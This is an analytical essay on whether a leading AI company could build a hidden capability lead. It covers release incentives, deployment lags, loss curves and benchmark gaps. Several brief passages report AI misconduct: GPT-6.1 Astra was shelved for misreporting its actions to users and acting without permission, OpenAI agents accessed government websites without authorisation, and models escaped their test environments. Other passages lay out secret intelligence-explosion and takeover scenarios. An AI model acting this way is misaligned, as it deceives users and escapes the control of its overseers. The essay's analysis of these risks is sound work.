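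However, he doesn't expect the company to keep the secret from everyone. He thinks it would tell the White House, so that the president would treat any whistleblower as a traitor rather than heed the warning. He also expects the Chinese government to find out. The Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress but not from Soviet spies. He says he could be wrong about secrecy altogether if training AGI requires learning from millions of customers.

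This is a prediction about the internal-public gap, and it leaves open how far ahead of its rivals the company would be.

The forum post on secret intelligence explosions gives a reason to think secrecy will get easier. Big secret projects usually need many people, any of whom might talk. AI workers can't leave the building, and their employer can read everything they write and erase their memories. A few trusted scientists could direct thousands of them, while other AI systems watched the remaining staff for leaks. The author guesses the project would cost $10–100 billion, which private investors could fund. OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round in 2025, and a company could also earn money from weaker models. Most of the data centres would be built before the explosion began, so outsiders might see no sudden construction. Even so, the author considers a secret intelligence explosion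 "somewhat unlikely".

A commenter thought that the scenario required a sudden jump in capability. He also thought that competition would reduce the value of a small lead, because cheap models can do much of the work of expensive ones, and that if only one or two companies could cause an intelligence explosion, governments would know which companies to watch. The author replied that progress could be smooth inside a company and still look sudden from outside. If a company keeps the same release schedule while its research accelerates, each release will be a bigger jump than the last. But the author also said that perhaps three companies might attempt an intelligence explosion at once, so the post's argument applies as much to several companies withholding models as to one company with a hidden lead.

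### Turning a lead into power

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superhuman AI would give a decisive military advantage over a nuclear power only if it undermined that country's ability to threaten retaliation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that military strength may depend mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Better AI might design a better drone in a day, but a company would still have to build a million of them, which would reveal its lead. A rival state that saw itself falling behind might respond with sabotage or a missile strike.

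Some routes to power need much less hardware. Chan and colleagues mention cyberattacks, which could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and the targeted persuasion of important officials by people with secret access to the best AI. Kokotajlo imagines a company taking over the US government from within, through lobbying and activism far more effective than anyone else's, rather than fighting it. These routes might not work, but they are the most compatible with secrecy. A company with a hidden lead but no factories of its own could make that lead decisive only if software and influence were enough, or if a state put its army and factories behind the company.

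### How large and how long-lived a lead must be

At today's pace of progress, a three-month lead is hard to distinguish from measurement error, and rivals might close it before anyone had to respond. Even if outsiders could test the company's best model, benchmark scores could not reveal a lead much shorter than six months.

The size of a decisive lead is much less certain. Kokotajlo's 0.3 to 3 years applies to a world where progress is already 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, so it doesn't follow that a company four months ahead today could dominate anyone. For a rough sense of scale, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* reports that effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with software efficiency, has grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, a six-month lead means about 3 times as much effective compute, a 15-month lead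 about 18 times, and a three-year lead 1,000 times.

A lead's duration matters as well as its size. If capabilities stay secret for three to nine months, a three-month lead may be over before the first announcement. A year-long lead gives outsiders time to compare several releases and see whether rivals match them.

Compounding makes it much harder to spot a lead in time. In the example based on Chan and colleagues' figures, A has finished four doublings after about 12.5 months, and its software is 2.6 times as good as B's. That lead equals about five months of progress at today's pace, or 6 ECI points, which is within the margin of error for some models. Less than five months later, A has finished its ninth doubling, and its lead equals about 14 months of progress at today's pace. Outsiders who waited for a clear gap in capability would have little time left to act on it. A difference in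 research speed, with A's work accelerating while B's does not, would warn them earlier.

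## Why companies withhold, stagger or advertise their models

Outsiders can't observe research speed directly. They mostly see releases and announcements, which companies time for their own reasons. A company with no lead may hold a model back, and outsiders may take the delay as a sign of a secret lead. A company with a large lead may hide it by continuing to release weaker models. Any company may also exaggerate what it has.

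### Holding back without a lead

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including 11 current or former employees of leading AI companies. Twenty gave a clear answer when asked whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Half of those 20 expected companies to keep such models internal, 20% expected companies to release them, and the rest thought it would depend on such things as the company's culture or what the government did.

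The most common argument for secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that releasing a model would help competitors. In 10 interviews, researchers mentioned compute, because chips serving customers can't run experiments at the same time. One guessed that $100,000 of compute might do AI research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries. In six interviews, researchers worried that others would misuse the model or copy it, for example by training another model on its answers (distillation).

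These opinions are weak evidence of how often companies will withhold models. The sample wasn't random, only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the researchers used Claude to help sort the answers. The reasons participants gave are still useful, because some apply to every company and others mainly to a leader.

All the leading companies need chips, so a delay for lack of them is about as likely whether or not the company has a hidden lead, which puts its likelihood ratio near 1. The same is true of delays for safety work or the voluntary federal review. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and a company without a lead could have taken just as long. A delay to prevent imitation does favour a hidden lead, because a company that trails its rivals has little worth copying. But outsiders seldom know the real reason for a delay, and a company that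 fears imitation can say it is worried about safety.

### Releasing despite a lead

The main pressure to release is money, which came up in 10 of the interviews. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that AI companies have to raise another $20 billion every year, so they need to show investors growing revenue. They can also lose customers to rivals with better models. Kahn (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, so losing a tenth of its sales for a month would cost it about $540 million.

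Some of the researchers pointed out that AI companies know little about other industries, so customers find valuable uses that the companies would miss. In seven interviews, researchers thought the government might intervene, and one expected the FBI to raid a company that kept such a model to itself. Kokotajlo acknowledged that companies may also need to learn from their users.

Strong public models help a company recruit, but so can a reputation for caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

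A company can still keep its best model private. One researcher expected companies to keep their largest models for themselves and sell cheaper ones distilled from them. Regular releases of good products are therefore only weak evidence against a hidden lead.

### Reasons to exaggerate

The more sceptical researchers in the interviews said that AI companies have an incentive to over-promise because they depend on investors. Lobbying can create the same incentive. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its successors. He used this to argue for slower development and for government help in coordinating it. He acknowledged that Anthropic's work on AI risk and regulation draws accusations of hype and of regulatory capture, or bending the rules in its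 own favour. The accusations don't make his claim false, but a company with this much to gain might make such a claim whether or not it were true, so outsiders need other evidence.

A company that fears a public backlash has the opposite incentive, to understate what its models can do.

Boasting is poor evidence of a hidden lead, since a company that wants to hide its lead has to keep quiet about it. If company A's chief executive hints at a far stronger internal model, the hint may well be true, but ordinary withholding or exaggeration explains it better than deliberate concealment does.

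### Releasing just enough to win

A company can also choose how much of a lead to show. Suppose company B's best public model scores 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Company A wants to sell the best model on the market without revealing more than it has to, and it decides that a margin of five points is enough. Its rule is then:

A's released score = A's internal score or B's released score + 5, whichever is lower

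With invented scores, the rule gives:

| A's internal score | B's internal score | A's released score | Gap outsiders see | A's real lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 171 | 169 | 171 | 2 | 2 |
| 176 | 169 | 174 | 5 | 7 |
| 190 | 169 | 174 | 5 | 21 |
| 190 | 190 | 174 | 5 | 0 |

Outsiders see the same five-point gap whether A's internal model scores 176 or 190. At the recent public rate of progress, A's real lead is six months in the first case and 18 months in the second, but the gap is equally likely in both cases, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. If B is also holding back a model that scores 190, A has no lead.

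Outsiders can learn more from B's next release. If B releases a model that scores 180, A can answer with a 185 almost at once if it has a 190 in reserve, but not if its best model scores 176. It would also be suspicious if A beat B by about five points every time, however large B's last step was, because A would probably be choosing its margin. A company that released everything it had would win by varying amounts and would sometimes lose.

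In the model, A can wait to see what B does, but in practice B may release first. Suppose there is a 30% chance that B overtakes A's 174-point model before A can respond, and that this would cost A $200 million in lost sales. Releasing a model that scores 180 would cut the chance to 10%, saving A $40 million on average. If showing the six extra points costs A less than $40 million, it will release the stronger model and outsiders will see an 11-point gap. If A's best model scores 176, the largest gap it can show is 7 points, so the two cases no longer look alike.

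Another assumption in the model is that customers buy whichever AI model is best. If they instead pay for every gain, A has a reason to keep releasing better models. Suppose each extra point brings in $50 million in sales and costs A $30 million in compute and lost secrecy. A then releases its best model and reveals its whole lead, whether that is 7 points or 21.

Finally, A needs fine control over what it releases. Weakening a model or distilling a smaller one takes work, and the result may miss the intended score by more than the margin.

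### When research is worth more than sales

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that the incentives will shift towards secrecy as AI takes over more of AI research. One reason is that releasing a model will slow work on the next one more than it does now. To release a model, a company has to build classifiers (programs that detect dangerous requests), design an interface, arrange secure hosting with cloud companies, and deal with lawyers and publicity. It also has to train the model in skills that its own research doesn't need, such as designing slides.

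Patel also expects releases to become unpopular. He thinks AI is probably a year or two away from automating some white-collar jobs completely. If every new model then puts another group of workers out of a job, companies may expect the government to punish them for releasing models but leave them alone if they only do research.

He also argues that releases will bring smaller benefits, because a company would earn far more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling slightly more access to its current models.

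The best reply comes from the startup founder whom Field and colleagues interviewed more than a year before Patel wrote. He thought people overestimate how likely secrecy is. Many researchers think mainly about superintelligence, he said, but their employers have to keep raising money, and holding a model back is expensive. Christiano raised the same objection to hoarding technology. A researcher at a leading company added that these companies have vast incentives to trade with the rest of the world, because they know so little about any field except AI.

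This is a good argument that companies will keep releasing something, but a weaker one that they will release their best models. Sales of less capable models can also pay for research if those models compete with what rivals sell. The need for revenue also varies. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November 2026, about four times the founder's yearly figure.

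Investors may not object to delays. When Anthropic announced one on 30 November, its shares opened about 7% higher, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. But one morning's trading doesn't prove much, and the rise may also reflect rumours the weekend before that Anthropic had made a breakthrough against encryption.

The incentives Patel describes could lead companies in general to withhold their best models, or could give one company a hidden lead, depending on what its rivals do. A company in third place is less likely to reach superintelligence first, so it has more reason to sell what it has now. If the leader stops releasing its best models and the others don't, public rankings could show it level with companies it is far ahead of.

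### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but dropped the plan on 28 September. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the new model was better at completing difficult tasks without human help, but less honest with users about what it had done and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI said it would concentrate on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable.

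OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra shows that it had an internal model that was better, at least at some tasks, than anything it had released. That alone isn't surprising, since every company has a better model shortly before it releases one. The size of the improvement would be more informative. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that people expected a major improvement. At the recent public rate, a month or two of progress is worth only one or two points. A much larger improvement so soon after GPT-6 Astra would suggest that OpenAI was releasing models from a reserve, but "major" is too vague to show whether the improvement was that large.

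If OpenAI is the possible leader, the three worlds predict different things after the cancellation:

| World | What OpenAI has lost | What outsiders would probably see next |
|---|---|---|
| Open gradual | Its only upgrade | OpenAI's public models fall behind until it trains another |
| Common withholding | One of several strong models | OpenAI soon releases a better model, and rivals quickly match it |
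| Single hidden lead | One of several strong models | OpenAI soon releases a better model, and rivals can't match it for a long time |

The cancellation itself is about equally likely in all three. OpenAI also had reasons to look careful. It had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after its AI agents accessed government websites without authorisation, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the cancellation, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Still, few companies would advertise that their new model deceives its users, so safety was probably a real reason for the decision.

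### Anthropic's delays

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, described several delays at Anthropic. They affect the two gaps differently:

| Decision | Effect on Anthropic's internal-public gap | Effect on its position against rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing the general release of new models until its misuse classifiers improve | Wider | None directly |
| Limiting employees' use of one new model during further testing | None directly | Weaker, because research is slower |
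| Delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks | Narrower for a time, if releases continue | Weaker |
| Waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable ones | None directly | Weaker, because research is slower |

News reports disagreed about what Anthropic had delayed by six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that it was a model's release. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that it was pretraining, the first large stage of training. The difference matters because a company that delays a release has a finished model that the public can't use, whereas a model whose pretraining is delayed doesn't exist yet.

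Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If that is true, none of them has a large lead, but the head of a company with a hidden lead would have good reason to write the same thing.

It is also unclear how much progress the delay loses. Six weeks of progress at the recent public rate is about 1.6 points. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports much smaller effects from a model built by the AI Futures Project. In that model, the pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait matters more, because if Anthropic kept it up throughout the takeoff, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two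 weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

In the open gradual world, the pretraining delay should eventually make Anthropic's next big release about six weeks late, though outsiders don't know the original date. If Anthropic has finished models in reserve, as it would under common withholding or with a hidden lead of its own, it can release one of them, and outsiders may never see the delay. They wouldn't see the 14-day wait in any of the three worlds unless someone reported it. Outside evaluators from METR and other organisations now have access similar to an employee's, so they might be able to confirm it. If Anthropic announced each wait as it began, outsiders would also learn when it had a new frontier model.

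A company that is far ahead loses a smaller share of its lead by waiting. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead but only about 8% of an 18-month one, so a voluntary delay is somewhat more likely if Anthropic has a large lead. But OpenAI also paused training that autumn, and models from several companies had escaped their test environments over the summer. A shared concern about safety would explain both delays even if neither company had a lead.

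Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) is more sceptical in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious. For example, a company whose new data centre was late might have to postpone training anyway and present the delay as caution.

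Amodei also wants a law that would make every leading company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Patel would also require the model to be publicly available for at least 90 days before its maker uses it this way. He argues that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to use for building the next one. His rule would make a hidden lead harder to build, because outsiders could test each model before it sped up its maker's research. But he would let companies make their public models refuse to do advanced AI research, so outsiders might not be able to test the ability that matters most for a growing lead.

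## Release dates and the lag behind internal use

To check a rule like Amodei's or Patel's, outsiders would have to know when a company first used a model for its own research. Usually they know only when the company released it. The time between the two dates is the deployment lag. The three worlds predict different lags, but they predict almost nothing about how often companies release models:

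| Sign | Open gradual | Common withholding | Single hidden lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases per year | Any number | Any number | Any number |
| Size of each step | Depends on the company's latest advance | Each company can choose it | Only the leader can choose it |
| Deployment lag | Short at every company | Long at every company | Long at the leader |

The size of the improvement between public releases becomes more informative when research speeds up. Suppose a company releases a model every three months, and its internal progress doubles from 14 to 28 ECI points a year. If its deployment lag stays the same, each release will improve on the last by 7 points instead of 3.5. If releases still improve by only 3.5 points, the gap between its internal and public models grows by 14 points a year. Small, regular improvements are therefore suspicious if there is separate evidence that the company's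 research has accelerated.

### Counting releases

The data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* include three OpenAI models from 2023, eight from 2024 and 15 from 2025, counting different sizes and updates separately. OpenAI had about half as many releases in 2024 as in 2025, but its best ECI score rose more, by 16.5 points compared with just under 10. Only five of the 15 models from 2025 beat all of OpenAI's earlier models, and one of those, GPT-5 Pro, did so by 0.3 points. Most of the others were smaller and cheaper versions, such as GPT-5 nano.

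OpenAI's releases in late 2025 are mild evidence against a large reserve. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 came out within about four months and added two points between them, compared with nearly five on the recent trend. Rationing could explain the shortfall, but Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154, five days after GPT-5.1. That would have been a good time for OpenAI to release a much stronger product if it had one ready, and GPT-5.2, its answer three weeks later, scored only 152. The evidence is only mild because the margins of error overlap.

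Frequent releases can also hide the fact that a model was pulled. OpenAI publishes a safety report, called a system card, with each major release. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on 3 September; *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October; *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October; and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. The reports came out three to five weeks apart. An outsider could not tell from those dates that OpenAI had pulled GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, which Hale (2026) reported at the time in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*.

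### Known lags

Calculating the lag between a model's first internal use and its release requires both dates, but companies often announce only the release date. A dash in this table marks a missing date and doesn't imply that the company has kept it secret.

| Model | Earliest internal date | Public release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About August 2022 (end of pretraining) | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
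| o1 | About November 2023 | 12 September 2024 (preview) | About 10 months |
| OpenAI's 2025 Mathematical Olympiad model | By July 2025 | — | — |
| Claude Mythos Preview | By April 2026 | — | — |
| Claude Fable 5 | — | June 2026 | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | — | From 3 September 2026 | — |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | By 28 September 2026 | Cancelled | None |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Possibly September 2026 | 9 November 2026 | Possibly 2 months |

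The internal dates for GPT-4 and o1 are calculated from the lags Redwood Research reported. The two lags measure different things, because a company can't use a model for much until some time after pretraining ends.

The Olympiad model reached gold-medal standard in the world's leading mathematics competition for school students. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Acharya and Delaney point out that OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August while planning to keep the Olympiad model unreleased for months, a practice they describe as increasingly normal. The competition result shows that the model was ahead in mathematics, but it may not have been ahead in the other things customers pay for.

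Anthropic had Mythos Preview by April 2026. In late June, according to the forum post *Model access for third-parties*, the public still couldn't buy access to the most powerful internal models at any price. Release dates can also be less definite than they look. Fable 5 has a June release date, but a commenter on the post remembers it being up for only "the day or so" at that point.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, starting on 3 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model was offered to a limited set of organisations that day and to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. The announcement also mentioned that Astra had already helped to solve open problems in mathematics, so OpenAI had clearly been using it for a while. The system cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 both have a section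 on internal deployment, where the date of first internal use would belong.

First internal use can be just as hard to date. A commenter on the access post expects companies to restrict their best models to an ever smaller group of employees, perhaps in a secret part of the company. Ten employees might then start using a model months before the others, leaving two possible dates for its first internal use.

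A list of completed lags also leaves out unreleased models, which matter most for a hidden lead. GPT-6.1 Astra has no completed lag because it never came out. If a company released its weaker models after a month and never released its best one, its average lag on this list would be one month.

### The two loss curves

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published measurements of models they hadn't released. The main one is pretraining loss, which Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. If it gives "chocolate" a probability of 50%, the loss on that word is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. At 80% the loss is 0.22. The model's loss, or log-perplexity, is the average over a long text.

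*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on code from the company's own codebase. GPT-6.2 Astra, released five days before the paper, has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model has a loss of 0.732. This means that GPT-6.2 Astra typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 47%, and the unreleased model about 48%.

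The 0.029 difference in loss between OpenAI's two models looks tiny, but losses change slowly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of released models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The difference between OpenAI's models is therefore a little over two months of progress at the new rate, or 16 months at the old one.

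The bend in the curve might be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the AI researcher Toby Ord suspects this. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test data. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the older part of the curve may not correct for that.

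Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own curve. It includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November, along with their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. A Chinese news article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists the figures. Here each internal model stands beside the highest-scoring Claude model that Anthropic had released by that month:

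| Month | Released model (loss, AECI) | Internal model (loss, AECI) | Loss gap | AECI gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | Fable 5.1 (0.248, 174.6) | 0.238, 175.8 | 0.010 | 1.2 |
| September | Opus 5.5 (0.243, 177.4) | 0.231, 181.8 | 0.012 | 4.4 |
| November | Fable 5.2 (0.237, 179.4) | 0.225, 186.3 | 0.012 | 6.9 |

This is the best public evidence so far about the gap between any company's internal and public models. Kaplan confirms that the November model is the most capable one Anthropic uses internally, so the gap that month was 6.9 points. The August and September gaps are minimums, because Anthropic may have had other strong models then that it hadn't yet released. If Opus 5.5 was already running in August, for example, the gap that month was at least 2.8 points. The gap probably grew during the autumn, but perhaps by less than the table suggests.

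How many months 6.9 points represents depends on the rate of progress:

| Rate used | Points per year | Time equal to 6.9 points |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's trend for the best public models | 14 | 6 months |
| Released Claude models, June to November (AECI) | 23 | 3.6 months |
| Anthropic's internal models, August to November (AECI) | 42 | 2 months |

The first row mixes two scales that aren't directly comparable, and the last relies on two models whose dates are known only to the month. The lag can also be estimated from when Anthropic's internal models passed Fable 5.2's score of 179.4, which was between August and September, roughly two months before Fable 5.2 came out. The Chinese article dates Fable 5.2 to September, which would fit if Anthropic finished it then.

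A company that tests its models carefully and releases every one of them could easily be two months ahead of its own products. The figures make it hard to believe in the strictest form of the open gradual world, in which companies release everything almost immediately, but they don't show that Anthropic is building up a reserve. A reserve would become more likely if Anthropic's public models were still well short of 186 next spring, although the pause in general releases that Amodei announced in November could also cause such a delay.

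The curves also don't rule out a stronger model that is still in training or testing, because Kaplan describes the best model Anthropic has *deployed* internally.

### What loss leaves out

Loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which it practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code. Kaplan uses OpenAI's own models to show how much this misses:

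| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose 22 points with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 all have a loss of 0.279, while their scores climb from 130 to 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most.

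An outsider who tracked only OpenAI's loss from 2023 to late 2025 would have missed the arrival of reasoning models. Mowshowitz remarks that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little on this measure. The opposite has happened since early 2026, with loss falling much faster but no comparable speedup in the ECI, according to METR findings reported by 机器之心.

The capability of OpenAI's unreleased model is therefore hard to estimate. The model has a better base than GPT-6.2 Astra, but its capability depends on what OpenAI has done with that base, and OpenAI has published no general capability score for it. At Anthropic, for example, the loss gap barely changed between August and November, while the AECI gap grew more than fivefold. Better training after pretraining could explain this, though some of the growth may come from the choice of models to compare.

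Loss is also easy to make worse on purpose. Kaplan lists several ways to do this without necessarily weakening the finished model, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining. Customers don't pay for low loss, so publishing a disappointing figure would do a company almost no harm. To look weaker on a broad capability index, however, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results. Davidmanheim, a forum writer who discussed Pachocki's proposal, thinks loss is harder to game than most measures, but agrees that sabotaging it would be fairly trivial.

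Pachocki and Kaplan both want companies to use such measures to agree on when to slow down, and Pachocki acknowledges that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Because the disclosures help competitors, they are more credible than a boast. They may still be incomplete, since a company with a hidden lead could publish everything except its best model.

### Why the curves don't show who is ahead

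Anthropic's best loss is 0.225 and OpenAI's is 0.732, but this gap doesn't show that Anthropic is far ahead, because each company measures its models on its own data and in its own units. For example, Anthropic cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

In a made-up example, two models predict the same 100-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 60. The first model's tokenizer cuts the passage into 100 tokens, so its loss is 0.60 per token. The second model's tokenizer cuts it into 150, so its loss is 0.40 per token. Dividing the total loss by the number of letters instead would give both models the same figure, provided they were tested on the same passage. OpenAI staff replied to Davidmanheim that such an adjustment wouldn't be hard, but neither company's published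 curve includes one.

The shapes of the curves are easier to compare than their heights. OpenAI's loss has fallen steeply since February. The loss of Anthropic's released models fell only slightly from 0.250 in April to 0.248 in August, then dropped to 0.237 by November. Both companies were therefore improving their pretraining quickly in the autumn, which fits common withholding and the open gradual world a little better than one company pulling ahead alone. But a fall of 0.01 may reflect a larger gain in capability on one company's data than on the other's.

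AECI scores are a better basis for comparison, because Anthropic has also tested OpenAI's public models. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, three points below Fable 5.2. With the equation that links the two gaps:

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI = (179.4 − 176.4) + (6.9 − OpenAI's internal-public gap) = 9.9 − OpenAI's internal-public gap

Anthropic says it has no score for OpenAI's unreleased model. If that model is three points better than GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic leads by about seven points, but if it is ten points better, the companies are level.

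The loss curve gives only a rough estimate of the missing figure. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's loss fell by 0.141 and its AECI score rose by about 27 points. At that rate, the unreleased model's extra 0.029 is worth between five and six points, and Anthropic's lead is about four. But the rate was very different between GPT-4o and o3, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. The three-point difference between the public models is also uncertain, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones.

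Some readers have called on Google to publish a curve as well. Until it does, a large lead at Google DeepMind would not show up in either of these curves.

### Whether the lag is growing

The public could fall further behind because the lag in months grows, or because the same lag comes to mean a bigger difference in capability. *Model access for third-parties* predicts both. The post is about safety researchers, auditors and others outside the companies who need good AI for their work. It calls the difference between the models they can use and those employees can use the *model access gap*, and guesses that public models will trail the best internal ones by three to six months.

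The author expects longer lags, mainly because governments are slow and will have more say over releases, but also because stronger models will need more vetting. Companies' need for revenue and the use of AI to speed up testing would shorten the lags, but the author thinks these effects are weaker. The post suggests that the Mythos generation might be the last that anyone can buy, though the author later put the chance at perhaps 10%. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since, so this hasn't happened.

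The second prediction is about arithmetic. The post measures a model by its uplift, the factor by which it speeds up software research:

cost of the lag = uplift from today's best model ÷ uplift from the best model one lag ago

If uplift grows ever faster, this ratio rises even when the lag stays fixed. The post illustrates this with forecasts from the AI Futures Project's model. The June 2028 figures for older models are the author's guesses.

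| Date in the forecast | Uplift from the best model | From one 3 months older | From one 6 months older |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | 2 | 1.5 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 |

In an explosive takeoff, which may not happen, a three-month lag makes outsiders 1.4 times slower than insiders in June 2028 and 20 times slower less than a year later. The author thinks these ratios exaggerate the effect, because AI speeds up most outsiders' work less than it speeds up software research. The same calculation applies to a company three months behind its rival.

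The few lags with known dates show no sign of getting longer. GPT-4 took about seven months to reach the public and o1 about ten, while the best estimate for Fable 5.2 is two. But the gap may well have widened in capability. Epoch AI found that progress nearly doubled in speed in April 2024. At the earlier pace, GPT-4's seven months amounted to about four ECI points, compared with 6.9 AECI points for Anthropic's gap in November 2026. The scales differ and the sample is tiny, but this fits the view that the gap is growing in capability and not in time.

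Access can also differ when the lag is zero. The post lists five causes of a model access gap, starting with the one the author thinks will matter most:

1. The company never releases its best models, or gives them only to selected partners.
2. It releases them late.
3. Its safeguards make the public version refuse requests that employees can make.
4. High prices or usage limits stop outsiders from running the model as much as employees do.
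5. Employees can train the model further for their own tasks, and outsiders can't.

Several commenters thought the author had underrated safeguards. One said that cybersecurity safeguards had recently been a huge problem for their team's safety research, and that Fable's safeguards caused refusals across a wider range of work. A METR employee said that always working under Fable's safeguards would badly hurt METR's ability to measure how well AI does AI research. OpenAI had given METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without such restrictions.

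Outsiders can't test a public model's skill at AI research if it refuses to do any, and Patel's rule would have the same problem. Release dates would then not reveal any lag in that skill, which is the one that could make a lead grow.

### The Astra head start

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, wrote on 5 September that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He said productivity had jumped so much that his team moved some plans forward by six months, from mid-2027 to OpenAI's autumn developer conference. Liberty (2026) quotes the post in *Living One Model Ahead* and asks whether such a private lead compounds faster than it spreads to competitors.

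Sottiaux's six months are a change in the schedule for some of one team's products. The deployment lag is a separate quantity and could have been a few weeks. Nor do the six months mean that OpenAI was that far ahead of Anthropic. A team can also bring forward the projects that AI helps with most and leave the rest on their original schedule, and Sottiaux had a new product to promote. His statement is decent evidence that internal deployment greatly speeds up some work, but such a statement would be unsurprising if OpenAI had Astra for a month or two before its customers did.

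On 8 September, five days after Astra's rollout began, OpenAI announced a mathematical proof by a model it called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". Releasing Astra had therefore not closed the gap between OpenAI's internal and public models. If that model later became GPT-6.2 Astra, its deployment lag was at least ten weeks, but OpenAI may equally have not released it.

Liberty worries most about companies such as Meta, which reportedly spends billions of dollars a year on Claude. A company that depends on a rival's public models gets each generation after the rival has worked with it, and perhaps with the next one too. The rival's internal-public gap is then part of the inter-company gap. Between OpenAI and Anthropic, the internal-public gaps may largely cancel out, since each company had a stronger model of its own in November.

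## Benchmark gaps between rival companies

If the internal-public gaps at OpenAI and Anthropic do cancel out, the gap between their released models is the real lead of one over the other. If they don't, a leader can make the public gap as small as it likes. The three worlds therefore differ less in the size of the gap than in what happens to it when somebody releases a better model:

| Sign | Open gradual | Common withholding | Single hidden lead |
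|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the best released models | Equal to the real lead | Small, because each company can answer the others | Whatever the leader chooses, up to its real lead |
| Changes of leader | Frequent only if the companies are close | Frequent, with quick replies on all sides | Only when the leader allows them |
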